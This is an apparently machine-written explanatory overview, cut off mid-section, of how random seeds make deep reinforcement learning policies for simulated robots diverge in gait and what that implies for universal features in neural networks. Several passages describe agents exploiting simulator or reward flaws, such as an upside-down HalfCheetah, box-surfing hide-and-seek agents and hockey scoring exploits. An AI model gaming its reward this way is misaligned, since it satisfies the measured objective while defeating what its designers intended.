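# Seed variance and divergent gaits in deep reinforcement learning for continuous control: what they show about universal features

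## What are a control policy, a random seed and a gait, and what would universal features be?

A control policy is a function that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network that engineers train rather than program by hand. They let the robot act, usually in simulation, and score the results with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to increase the reward. Legged robots now walk, run and jump over obstacles using policies trained this way.

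Training involves chance at several points, and one number, the random seed, determines most of the random choices. Two training runs that differ only in the seed can produce robots that move differently. The universality hypothesis, which comes from research on the internals of neural networks, is that networks trained independently on similar tasks develop the same internal features. Whether the different movements conflict with this hypothesis depends on whether the runs differ only in how the legs move or also in the computation that produces the movement.

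### The training loop

HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that serves as a common test problem, shows how training works. It is a flat figure with a torso, a back leg and a front leg, and it can move only in a vertical plane. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the reference page of the software library that distributes it, lists what goes in and out. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time the policy receives 17 numbers. Eight are positions: the height and tilt of the body, and the angles of the two thighs, two shins and two feet. The other nine are velocities: the forward, vertical and rotational speed of the body, and the speeds of the same six joints. By default the distance along the track is not among them. The policy then outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the six joints. The simulator moves the body forward in time, and the program computes the reward for that step:

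reward = Δx / Δt − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄² + a₅² + a₆²)

Here Δx is the distance moved forward during the step, Δt is 0.05 seconds, and a₁ to a₆ are the torques. The first term is forward speed, which is negative if the cheetah runs backward. The second is a control cost that penalizes large torques. A cheetah running at 5 meters per second with every torque at its limit receives a reward of 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 for the step.

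An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and does not end early even if the cheetah lands on its back. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Because the speed terms add up to 20 times the distance covered, and the control cost is at most 600, a return of 5,000 means that the cheetah covered between 250 and 280 meters. The return does not show how the cheetah moved, because the formula has no term for posture, the order in which the feet land, or which way up the body is.

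After collecting some experience, the training algorithm changes the network's weights, and the loop starts again. Training usually aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. With a typical γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (five seconds, for HalfCheetah) counts for a little over a third of its value. A run is one complete training of a policy.

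Three algorithms come up repeatedly in this field:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) tries out the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far any one update can shift the policy.
- Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) keeps a store of past experience, trains two extra networks to predict the return that follows an action, using the lower of their two predictions as the training target, and moves the policy toward actions with a high predicted return.
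- Random search makes random changes to the weights of the policy, runs episodes with the changed copies, and moves the weights in the direction of the changes that earned more.

### What a random seed fixes, and what it may not

Computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) identifies the places where training commonly uses such numbers. The network starts with random weights. The policy tries random variations on its actions to explore. Many algorithms learn from random batches of stored experience, which sets the order of the training data. The environment may also be random. In HalfCheetah, each episode begins with small random shifts to the body's positions and velocities.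 Researchers refer to "the seed", but in practice they often give the same number to several generators. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a routine that seeds Python, the numerical library NumPy and the neural network library PyTorch.

Small initial differences matter more in reinforcement learning than in training an image classifier. Two classifiers with different seeds still learn from the same images, but a robot's experience depends on its own earlier actions, so two policies that start slightly apart collect different data, which pushes them further apart. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. They built a version of the deep Q-learning algorithm whose runs on the Atari game Breakout produced identical weights, then reintroduced one source of randomness at a time. A single source could change performance substantially.

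Two training runs with the same seed can still give different results. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add a list of numbers can change the last digits of the sum. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of operations in parallel, do not always keep the same order. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms, or between a GPU and an ordinary processor, even with identical seeds. The simulator can also add variation. MuJoCo, the physics engine under HalfCheetah, is deterministic in its standard form, but MuJoCo's *Simulation* notes that in many physical systems tiny numerical differences grow exponentially until the trajectories diverge. The engine's newer GPU version is not deterministic, according to MuJoCo's documentation. For Isaac Lab, a popular GPU-based training framework,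 *Reproducibility and Determinism* guarantees identical results for rigid robots on the same hardware and software version, with exceptions when a program changes physical parameters mid-simulation. It does not guarantee them across different hardware.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) show how much the seed matters when everything else is fixed. Their paper, *GzDRL*, presents a training framework that keeps the simulator and the policy strictly synchronized. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover in ten runs, five with the same seed and one with each of the seeds 1, 5, 25, 42 and 125. The hardware, settings and environment seed were the same in every run. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, and they saved a copy of the policy every 50,000 steps and scored every copy on the same 20 episodes.

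The five runs with the same seed had identical learning curves, a final return of 18.43 and identical network weights. With five different seeds, the curves spread widely. The final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean, and no two saved networks matched. Since the environment's seed did not change, the spread must come from the initial weights, exploration and the order of the data. Five runs are a small sample, but they show that changing the seed is enough to change the return. They don't show whether it also changes how an agent moves, since the test used a hovering drone, which has no gait.

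### Gaits as timing

A legged robot's gait is a repeating pattern of limb movement, defined by the timing of foot contacts. Zhang, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators*, measure this timing relative to the right front foot. One gait cycle is the time from one touchdown of that foot to the next, which they scale to 2π, a full circle. Each other foot touches down at some angle within the cycle, so three angles describe the gait of a four-legged robot. An angle of 0 means that a foot lands together with the right front foot, and an angle of π means that it lands half a cycle later.

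| Gait | Left front | Right hind | Left hind | Feet that land together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | π | π | 0 | Diagonal pairs |
| Pace | π | 0 | π | The two feet on each side |
| Bound | 0 | π | π | Front pair, then hind pair |
| Pronk | 0 | 0 | 0 | All four |

Real robots only approximate these values. Zhang and colleagues average the three angles over two cycles and assign the nearest ideal gait, unless the distance to it exceeds 2, in which case they record a transition. Any two gaits in the table are about 4.4 apart on this measure, so the cutoff is just under half that distance, and a fairly irregular trot is still classified as a trot. The scheme also works only if every foot lands, but in some of their experiments, some retrained policies kept the right front foot permanently in the air and others kept the left one up.

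The table covers only the simplest cases. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, work with eleven gaits, including walks, a canter and two kinds of gallop, which have offsets other than 0 and π. They treat body height, foot clearance and foot placement separately, as style, so two robots can both trot and still look different. In their framework the user imposes the gait. They note that the gait more commonly emerges from the reward and the training schedule, most often as a trot on flat ground. HalfCheetah has two feet and therefore a single offset. Its feet land together when the offset is near 0 and alternate when it is near π.

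The gait phase is the robot's current position within the gait cycle, written as an angle from 0 to 2π on the same circle.

### The universality claim

The best-known statement of universality comes from research on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents three claims as speculative. The first is that networks consist of features. A feature is a number computed from the input and represented in the network's hidden activity, either by one neuron or by a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. For example, one neuron might respond to curves of a certain orientation. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which are small subnetworks that carry out recognizable computations, such as detecting cars by combining wheel and window detectors. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

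"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reported curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four differently built vision networks. It called this evidence anecdotal. It also warned that correlated neurons in two networks may not represent the same thing, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector will be active on many of the same pictures. According to the paper, if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every new model, but if it mostly fails, they must study each important network from scratch. The paper also allowed for intermediate cases, and later writers distinguish strong from weak universality.

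Researchers have since measured agreement between networks on a larger scale, and found that it depends on what is compared. Whole layers agree well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview, collects findings that networks with different starting weights, sizes and designs learn similar representations, and that the similarity increases as networks get larger and better. Training seems to create much of this agreement. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 trained models, which average 0.196 on a universality score, while a representation built from the raw pixels scores 0.031.

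Individual parts of networks match less closely. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five small language models from different training runs and found that fewer than 6% of neurons had a close counterpart in another model. Yet switching off those few disrupted the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) retrained small language models up to 50 times and looked for matching attention heads, the components that move information between words. In an eight-layer model, the average match fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, while the stream of activity that runs through all the layers stayed comparatively stable.

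Some apparent differences between seeds may come from the choice of coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that networks trained from two seeds learn the same features, once the activity of one is rotated to line up with the other's. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also weakens a well-known counterexample. It finds that networks trained on modular addition, which an earlier study had described as learning unrelated circuits, share the same underlying geometry. These results come from networks for vision, language and arithmetic, none of which controls a body.

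In control, many plausible universal features are already inputs to the policy. Body tilt, for example, is one of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, so finding it inside every trained network would not be surprising. Gait phase is a better test because it is not an input, and a network that uses it has to compute it from joint angles and velocities. If policies from many seeds all represented gait phase and computed it in the same way, that would be an interesting kind of universality.

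### Four levels of agreement

Two policies for the same robot can agree or differ at four levels.

| Level | What one compares | Agreement between two HalfCheetah policies |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Total reward per episode | Both earn about 5,000 |
| Movement | Gait, style, and the positions and velocities the robot passes through | Both alternate their feet at the same rate |
| Hidden features | Quantities that the hidden activity represents | Both represent gait phase |
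| Circuits | How the weights compute features and combine them into actions | Both derive gait phase from the same joints by the same steps |

Two policies show behavioral divergence if they move differently, and mechanistic divergence if their networks differ in features or circuits. Circuits compute the features and turn them into actions. They include the readout, the final set of weights that converts hidden features into motor commands, because two networks can have the same features and combine them differently at this step.

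Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the next. Two HalfCheetah policies can earn equal returns with different gaits, because the reward depends only on speed and torque. Two policies can also move identically but differ internally, since more than one computation can produce the same commands. Some differences in weights don't affect the computation at all. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Mechanistic divergence therefore means an internal difference that remains after accounting for such reordering. The five hover policies with different seeds had no saved network in common, but a mismatch in raw weights could not show whether their mechanisms differed.

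## How differently do policies trained with different seeds behave?

Researchers usually report seed variance as a spread in returns. Three different situations can produce such a spread, and papers often report them as one:

- Some runs fail to learn. One HalfCheetah runs while another shuffles on the spot.
- Every run learns the same gait, but some perform it better. Two cheetahs alternate their feet, and one of them takes longer strides or wastes less torque.
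- Runs learn different gaits. One cheetah alternates its feet and another lands on both at once.

Only a difference in gait bears directly on universality. A network from a failed run may lack a feature for gait phase, as an untrained network would, because it never learned to run. A better and a worse version of one gait could easily use the same features. The most informative case would be two runs that earn about the same return with different gaits, because then neither policy is just a worse version of the other. Few such pairs are well documented.

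### Early evidence from returns

The best-known demonstration that seeds matter is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained HalfCheetah ten times with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over all of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

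All ten runs used the same algorithm and settings, so the test had no real difference to detect. The experiment was a warning about the practice, common at the time, of averaging five runs or fewer, since luck with so few seeds could make a method look much better or worse than it was. The p-value is less useful as a measure of how large seed variance is, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five and the main text does not explain how the team chose this one.

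The experiment also doesn't show how the cheetahs moved, because Henderson and colleagues compared returns, not gaits. The lower curve could reflect a couple of runs that never learned, slower versions of the same gait, or a different gait. Their comparison of algorithms has the same ambiguity. PPO's average return on HalfCheetah was 3,043 over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,920 to 4,165. That result could come from five mediocre policies, or from three good ones and two that barely moved.

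The paper's clearest example of a misleading return comes from Swimmer, a chain of segments in a water-like fluid. A policy can settle into curling up and flailing, which earns a return of about 130. Its learning curve rises and levels off as it would for a policy that had learned to swim, and only a video shows the difference. A return of 130 would have met the 128.25 threshold, one of those that Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used to compare methods on this task in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their own method reached 361. Henderson and colleagues recommended that researchers show the learned behavior along with the returns. They do not report how many runs ended in flailing, so the example does not show how often a seed leads to this behavior.

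Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, gives plainer cases of failure. He trained ten policies on Pendulum, where the task is to balance a single joint upright. Three failed, although the runs differed only in the seed and he had already fixed the bugs in his code. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. He also points to a published plot for HalfCheetah with a sparser reward, in which about a quarter of the runs earned almost nothing. Neither example shows any sign of alternative gaits.

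### One hundred seeds of random search

Mania and colleagues were able to train far more runs than this because their method, augmented random search, takes little compute. It trains a linear policy, which multiplies the sensor readings by a table of numbers to get the motor commands. For HalfCheetah, with 17 inputs and 6 outputs, the table has 102 numbers. The policy has no hidden layer, which limits what we can conclude from the results about features inside neural networks.

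At each step the algorithm draws a set of random changes δ to the table M. It runs one episode with a small multiple of each change added and one with the same amount subtracted, keeps the b changes that gave the best returns, and updates the table:

M ← M + α / (b × σ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

Here r₊ and r₋ are the returns with the change added and subtracted, σ is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update, and α sets the step size.

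Training starts with every entry of M at zero, so all runs begin with the same policy, which applies no torque. The seed affects only which changes to M the algorithm tests and the randomness in the simulated environments. Differences in initial weights therefore can't explain any divergence between these runs.

After tuning the settings on three seeds, Mania and colleagues trained policies on all six tasks with each of 100 new, randomly drawn seeds. The tasks were Swimmer, HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid, a simulated person. Training succeeded on about 70% of seeds for every task except Walker2d, where the rate was only 20%. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a 70% success rate is about ten percentage points, so sampling luck cannot explain the substantial failure rate on most of these tasks.

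HalfCheetah depended least on the seed. This is surprising because it was Henderson and colleagues' main example of trouble with seeds. The two teams used different algorithms and kinds of policy, so the seed's effect evidently depends on the combination of body and training method, and a study of one algorithm on one robot is a poor guide to other combinations.

The 30% of runs that failed did so for different reasons. On some seeds, the algorithm would have found a good policy with more training. On others, it settled into a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though much better ones exist. The success rate therefore depends partly on when the experimenters stopped training.

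The most interesting runs came from Humanoid, where some policies hopped on one leg, some walked backward, and some traveled in a swirling motion. These gaits differ in more than speed or smoothness. Researchers had seen several humanoid gaits before, and Mania and colleagues argue that their larger sample gives a better idea of how common they are. Unusual gaits do recur in the sample, but the paper gives no count for each gait, so readers can't tell whether they make up 5% of runs or 25%.

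The odd gaits also appeared on the seeds that trained more slowly. On a machine with 48 processors, 25 of the 100 seeds reached a return of 6,000 within 13 minutes and 50 did so within 21 minutes, while the other half took longer or never did. A humanoid that hops on one leg may be stuck with a worse solution than one that walks. The gaits show that different seeds can produce different behavior, but without returns for each gait, it is unclear whether hopping and walking backward work as well as normal walking.

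### Simulator exploits

A simulator exploit is a behavior that earns reward through a flaw in the simulated physics or the reward function. Exploits could also make policies diverge if policies find the flaw with only some seeds.

Irpan describes a well-known candidate, a HalfCheetah that moves forward while lying on its back. It learned with normalized advantage functions, an algorithm that, like TD3, learns to predict the returns of actions. He guesses that early in training, the policy learned to fall forward consistently because this earned more reward than standing still. In his account, it then found that a single burst of force produced a flip and a little more reward. Once it flipped reliably, it ended up on its back, where pushing itself along was probably easier to learn than getting up and running. He did not test this explanation.

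Irpan classifies the upside-down cheetah as a poor local optimum, although it looks like an exploit. He reserves the term "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. The classification makes sense, since the cheetah needs only a reward that ignores posture, not an error in the physics. Because this is one run, it shows that HalfCheetah can learn to travel on its back, but not how many seeds would lead to that result.

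Stories of exploits usually have this limitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The agents first discovered that they could run away forever, so the hiders always won. After the researchers fixed this, the seekers eventually learned to use a bug in the physics engine to "surf" on boxes and get around the hiders' forts. Each discovery came after changes to the environment or to the opposing team's strategy, so the sequence cannot show how often different seeds find the same exploit in a fixed environment.

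The closest thing to a count for legged robots is in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues, 2021). They trained two simulated robots, the two-legged Bolt and the four-legged Solo, with five seeds for each version of the training. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of TD3 that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. In the baseline version, the robot had to stay close to a target speed and sideways position, and got more reward for using less torque and energy.

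None of the five baseline seeds produced a natural gait. The policies quickly settled into irregular movement, with short, rapid steps on almost straight legs. According to the authors, all five exploited flaws in the simulator, which left out effects such as joint friction and the dynamics of real motors, and was inaccurate in modeling the moment when a foot starts to slip. The authors set no numerical test for an exploit, so the count rests on their own judgment of the movement, and they were arguing for an alternative.

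In that alternative, an episode ended if the robot's center of mass strayed too far from the path of a simple model, a weight bouncing on a springy leg. Solo then trotted in every experiment and Bolt ran. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues report that limb coordination became more similar across seeds, but they support this with videos rather than a statistic. In the simulator, the baseline policies did as well as the natural gaits or slightly better on learning speed, stability and energy use, so these measures alone gave no reason to distrust them. Very different movement can therefore go with similar performance, but the contrast in this experiment came from changing the training conditions, and every baseline seed led to exploits.

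The clearest count of strategies by seed comes from the ice hockey video game NHL 26. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes a method for finding scoring exploits in the game and includes a baseline of 20 agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The seeds changed the initial networks and the random states of the game. Nine agents ended up scoring with a snap shot and eleven with a backhand, all from similar positions.

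With the reward fixed, runs with different seeds split almost evenly between two solutions. They showed little variety beyond those two, which the researchers regarded as a drawback because game testers want to find many exploits. Twenty runs give at least a 95% chance of seeing a third strategy that occurs in 14% or more of runs, so the lack of variety is worth taking seriously. The study covers hockey shots rather than gaits, but it reports how many runs produced each behavior, which the locomotion studies mostly do not.

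### Choosing among seeds for a real robot

In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated robot arm on several assembly tasks, including picking up a peg and inserting it into a hole. Episodes started from a wide range of situations, including some with the peg already in the gripper or partly inserted. Policies trained with different seeds sometimes behaved very differently. Some learned to turn the peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching hold of it again.

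The trick worked in simulation but often failed on the real arm, because it requires exact timing and a gripper that behaves just like the simulated one. Unlike a pure exploit, it is something a real robot could do in principle. The team did have to guard against pure exploits. For example, if they modeled the gripper with unconstrained joints, a policy could use deformations that the real gripper does not allow.

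To address this, Yin and colleagues trained policies with several seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions in the simulator, and kept the policy that still completed the task most often. Noise should hurt a strategy that depends on split-second timing more than one that holds on to the peg. They report that success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot, but do not give the coefficient, the number of seeds they trained, or the share that learned to drop the peg.

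For the real arm, the team trained a camera-based network to imitate a policy from the simulator. It inserted the peg in 85% of 41 attempts, but only 22% of attempts succeeded without the arm letting go and grasping again or otherwise retrying. Some retries may have been recoveries from a failed first attempt, so the 22% figure does not measure how much of the dropping trick remained.

The peg-insertion seeds are the strongest evidence among these cases that divergence has practical consequences. The policies had learned the task, but their strategies differed enough to determine whether they worked outside the simulator. The work is also recent and used large-scale training, so the effect is not confined to the less stable methods of 2017. We don't know how similar the policies' returns were.

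### Measuring movement directly

Researchers have to measure the movement itself to separate gait from quality. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) measured the movement of a simulated sprinter with 136 muscles, whose policy learned to run without human motion to copy. The reward combined forward speed, a penalty for forcing joints past their limits, and a fixed bonus for staying up and in lane. They trained the policy with five seeds using FastTD3, a version of TD3 for very large amounts of simulated experience.

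All five sprinters covered between 98 and 101 meters in ten seconds. Wang and colleagues plotted the joint angles for each seed. The hips moved much the same way in every run, and the left and right legs matched. The arms varied more, and two runs had a pronounced arm swing. The distances were so close that failed or incomplete learning cannot explain the difference.

This comes close to the informative case, in which policies perform equally well but move differently. But the difference is in the arms, which the authors suggest matter less to the reward. The leg motion was so similar that all five sprinters were presumably using the same gait in different styles. Changing the algorithm had a much larger effect than changing the seed. With PPO, the sprinters took shorter strides and covered only about 60 meters in ten seconds.

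Philipp, López and Triesch (2026), in *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, used PPO to teach a simulated infant to roll from its back onto its front, with 36 training runs for a nine-month-old body and 18 for each of three younger ones. Every trained model rolled in only one direction, left or right. The two directions should be equally good for a symmetric body, so this is probably a real case of different movements with equal return. It is a mild case, since the movements are mirror images of each other.

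The study also found that most models rolled in more than one way, so a seed does not usually fix a single pattern of movement. Philipp and colleagues classified the rolls by whether each moving limb reached its top speed before, with or after the torso. Fewer than 20% of the models used a single pattern over 100 test rolls, which differed only in small random changes to the starting position of the limbs.

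Zhang and colleagues tested their four-legged robot from 500 random starting states. In one configuration, it settled within ten seconds into a trot from some states and a different gait from others. These tests varied the starting state, not the training seed, so anyone who compares seeds using one video per policy can mistake an effect of the starting state for an effect of training.

Tests on physical robots add further noise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports on a low-cost robot arm that learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In twelve pairs of tests, the same trained network faced the same ten object placements twice, and its scores did not always match. The seeds seemed to differ too. For SmolVLA, one of the models, they differed in whether the arm started moving at all, so the difference was in failed runs. But the statistical evidence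 for a seed effect was borderline (p = 0.03 on the shared placements and p = 0.07 on all placements). Without the repeat tests, the researchers could have attributed all the variation to the seeds.

The table shows what each study compared across runs.

| Study | Body or task | Runs | What the researchers compared | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 10 | Return | Unclear which kind |
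| Irpan | Pendulum | 10 | Return | Failed runs |
| Mania and colleagues | Six tasks | 100 per task | Return, with gaits described in words | Failed runs; different gaits on Humanoid |
| Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues | Bolt and Solo | 5 per version | Return, energy use, video | Exploits on every baseline seed |
| *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* | Ice hockey game | 20 | Shot type and position | Two strategies, split 9 to 11 |
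| Yin and colleagues | Peg insertion | Not stated | Behavior, success under noise | Different strategies |
| Wang and colleagues | Sprinter | 5 | Distance, joint angles | Same leg motion, different arm swing |
| Philipp and colleagues | Infant rolling | 18 or 36 per age | Direction, limb timing | Left or right; several patterns within most models |

Comparisons of foot-contact timing across training seeds are hard to find, although tools such as the three-angle measure of gait exist. To count gaits properly, researchers would need to train many policies and set aside those that failed to reach a minimum return. They would then test each remaining policy from many starting positions, group the policies by contact timing, and compare returns between the groups. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Mania and colleagues trained 100 humanoids in 2018, and the 2026 sprinter trains in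 about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

The number of runs matters as much as the measurement. Studies commonly use five seeds, but if a gait occurs in 20% of runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five will show it. Even if all five use the same gait, as the sprinters apparently did, other gaits could still account for up to 45% of runs (at 95% confidence).

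## Why does one reward produce several gaits, and what makes runs agree?

A reward rarely specifies a gait. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, depends only on speed and torque. This explains why several gaits are possible, but not why different runs settle on different gaits and stay with them.

### A return with two peaks

The simplest explanation is that the return has several peaks. Suppose that a policy has a single weight, x, and that its return is

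J(x) = −(x² − 1)² + 0.2x

Training moves x in small steps in the direction that increases J and stops where the slope, −4x(x² − 1) + 0.2, is zero. The return peaks at about 0.2 near x = 1.02 and at about −0.2 near x = −0.97. Between these peaks, it falls to a minimum of about −1 near x = −0.05. A run that starts to the right of −0.05 climbs the higher peak, and a run that starts to the left climbs the lower one. If the starting weights come from a standard normal distribution, about 48% of runs start on the left and end with the worse policy, although all runs use the same reward and algorithm.

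The example also suggests judging a remedy by whether it removes the lower peak or only makes runs less likely to climb it. If the starting points have a mean of x = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, almost all runs agree, with only about 2% climbing the lower peak. But that peak still exists, and runs from a different starting distribution would climb it again. Raising the reward's coefficient from 0.2 to above about 1.54 removes the lower peak, so every run climbs the same one.

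The evidence is mixed on whether the return of a real policy, with its thousands of weights, has separate peaks. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps returns around the solutions found for several simulated bodies, including HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The maps showed more peaks and more noise as episodes got longer when the optimizer adjusted the torque at every time step directly. They showed far fewer peaks, which looked almost round, when PPO or SAC adjusted the weights of a neural network instead. But each map centers on one solution, so it could easily miss another gait far away in weight space.

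In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) mixed the weights of two trained policies in varying proportions. For each environment, they took 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs, and tested 100 mixtures per pair. They counted how often a mixture's return fell below a tenth of the worse policy's return. Pairs from the same run showed almost no such collapses, even when the two policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. For pairs from different runs, a wide range of mixtures had low returns. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specializes in its own family of behaviors.

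A valley of low return between two runs doesn't prove that their gaits differ, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its behavior. For example, one network might have a hidden neuron that responds to the left knee, followed by one that responds to the right knee. A second network might have the same two neurons in the opposite order. If the two networks' weights are averaged, both neurons respond to the average of the two knees, and the robot may well fall, even though the original networks produce the same gait. Rahn and colleagues leave open whether barriers of low return separate significantly different behaviors.

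### Small updates with large effects

In the same study, Rahn and colleagues trained TD3, SAC and PPO with 20 seeds each and saved ten policies from every run. They applied 1,000 alternative versions of the next training update to each of the 600 policies and measured the return after each one. The main finding was that policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how much a single update could change their return. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. The damaged policies typically moved like the others until a sudden misstep, after which Walker2d fell over and HalfCheetah got stuck.

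Two SAC policies from training on the one-legged Hopper had similar returns but different gaits. One hopped in a curved posture and was sometimes faster but prone to falling, while the other stayed upright and hopped steadily. This comparison of two policies illustrates the contrast but doesn't show how often seeds end in each gait.

The return may not be a smooth hill for a run to climb. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that in some classes of control problem the return is such a jagged function of the weights that it has no gradient to estimate. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) concludes that the shape of the return, which depends heavily on the environment, would make training difficult even with perfect gradients. Where the return is jagged, a single update can redirect a run, so the starting point determines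 less of the outcome than in the two-peak example.

Rahn and colleagues also tried rejecting any update that made the worst outcomes worse. This made many policies more stable within forty updates. The procedure requires many test episodes, and Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, developed a less demanding one. They trained PPO with a second network that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and penalized distributions with extreme tails. Averaged over ten seeds, the standard deviation of the return after an update fell from 799 to 196 on Walker2d and from 234 to 58 on Hopper, but rose from 265 to 413 on HalfCheetah.

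Both methods steer a run away from fragile policies. This might also reduce the number of gaits if some gaits are inherently fragile, as the curved hop seems to be. But the two teams measured the spread of returns, not whether different seeds produced the same gait.

The training algorithm also influences which kind of peak a run reaches. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares how much random change to its weights a successful policy tolerates before it fails. Policies from evolution strategies, a relative of random search, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure. The tasks were classic control problems and grid mazes, so the result may not carry over to legged robots.

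### Policies that generate their own data

In the two-peak example, the starting weight alone determines the result. In reinforcement learning, chance events during training also matter, because the policy produces the data it learns from.

Suppose a policy starts each episode by choosing gait A with probability p and gait B otherwise, and both gaits earn a return of exactly 1. A basic policy-gradient rule adjusts the log-odds of A, log(p / (1 − p)). With a step size of 1, it adds 1 − p after an episode with gait A and subtracts p after an episode with gait B. The average change is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so the reward favors neither gait. A single run can still drift toward one gait by chance. Starting from p = 50%, three A episodes in a row raise p to 76%. This happens in 22% of runs, and another 22% move equally far toward B. After that, about three quarters of the new data come from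 the gait that was chosen three times.

PPO and most other current algorithms compare each return with an expected return, which would stop this drift if the returns were exactly equal. But returns are noisy, and gaits improve with practice. A gait that gets more practice by luck soon earns higher returns than the other gait, and the algorithm then favors it because of those returns. Irpan's guess about the upside-down HalfCheetah fits this pattern. He suggested that once the policy flipped reliably, most of its experience came from lying on its back.

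This feedback loop is more random than one might expect. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of deep Q-learning on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. These mostly unnecessary changes were a significant source of exploration.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger tested how much the start of training matters in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021). They trained an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images, using 40 seeds on each of the five tasks with the highest relative variance in a standard collection. For each task they also prepared ten combinations of initial weights and initial random experience, and trained two runs from each, with all later randomness independent. The scores of the paired runs hardly correlated, so initial weights did not divide runs into good and bad ones. With only ten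 pairs per task, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and it compared scores, not gaits. The result fits with the 100-seed study of random search, in which runs diverged although they all started with the same all-zero weights.

In some tasks, much of the variance came from a few runs that failed early. On the walker task, several runs learned nothing in the first 500 episodes, and most of those had still learned nothing after 1,000. Bjorck and colleagues traced these failures to the last step of the policy, which uses the tanh function to squeeze each output between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0002 at an input of 5. Because the learning signal is multiplied by this slope, a policy that pushes every joint to its limit learns thousands of times more slowly. All the runs seemed to begin in this saturated state, and most left it, but the failed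 ones stayed in it throughout.

Bjorck and colleagues then combined three fixes. They rescaled the activity of the last hidden layer to a fixed length, penalized large values before the tanh, and gave the image-processing layers extra training at the start. Over 40 seeds, the standard deviation on the walker task fell from 350.1 to 6.2, and the average score rose from 769 to 964. With two further changes, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell by more than two thirds. However, the combined agent did worse than the original on the cheetah and on a walking quadruped. They tested only one agent on one collection of tasks, and they expect that the right fixes depend on the algorithm.

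This work shows that a large part of seed variance can be an avoidable numerical problem. The fixes prevented failed runs, but the 40 walkers with nearly identical scores may still walk differently, since the study measured only the score.

### Rewards for standing still

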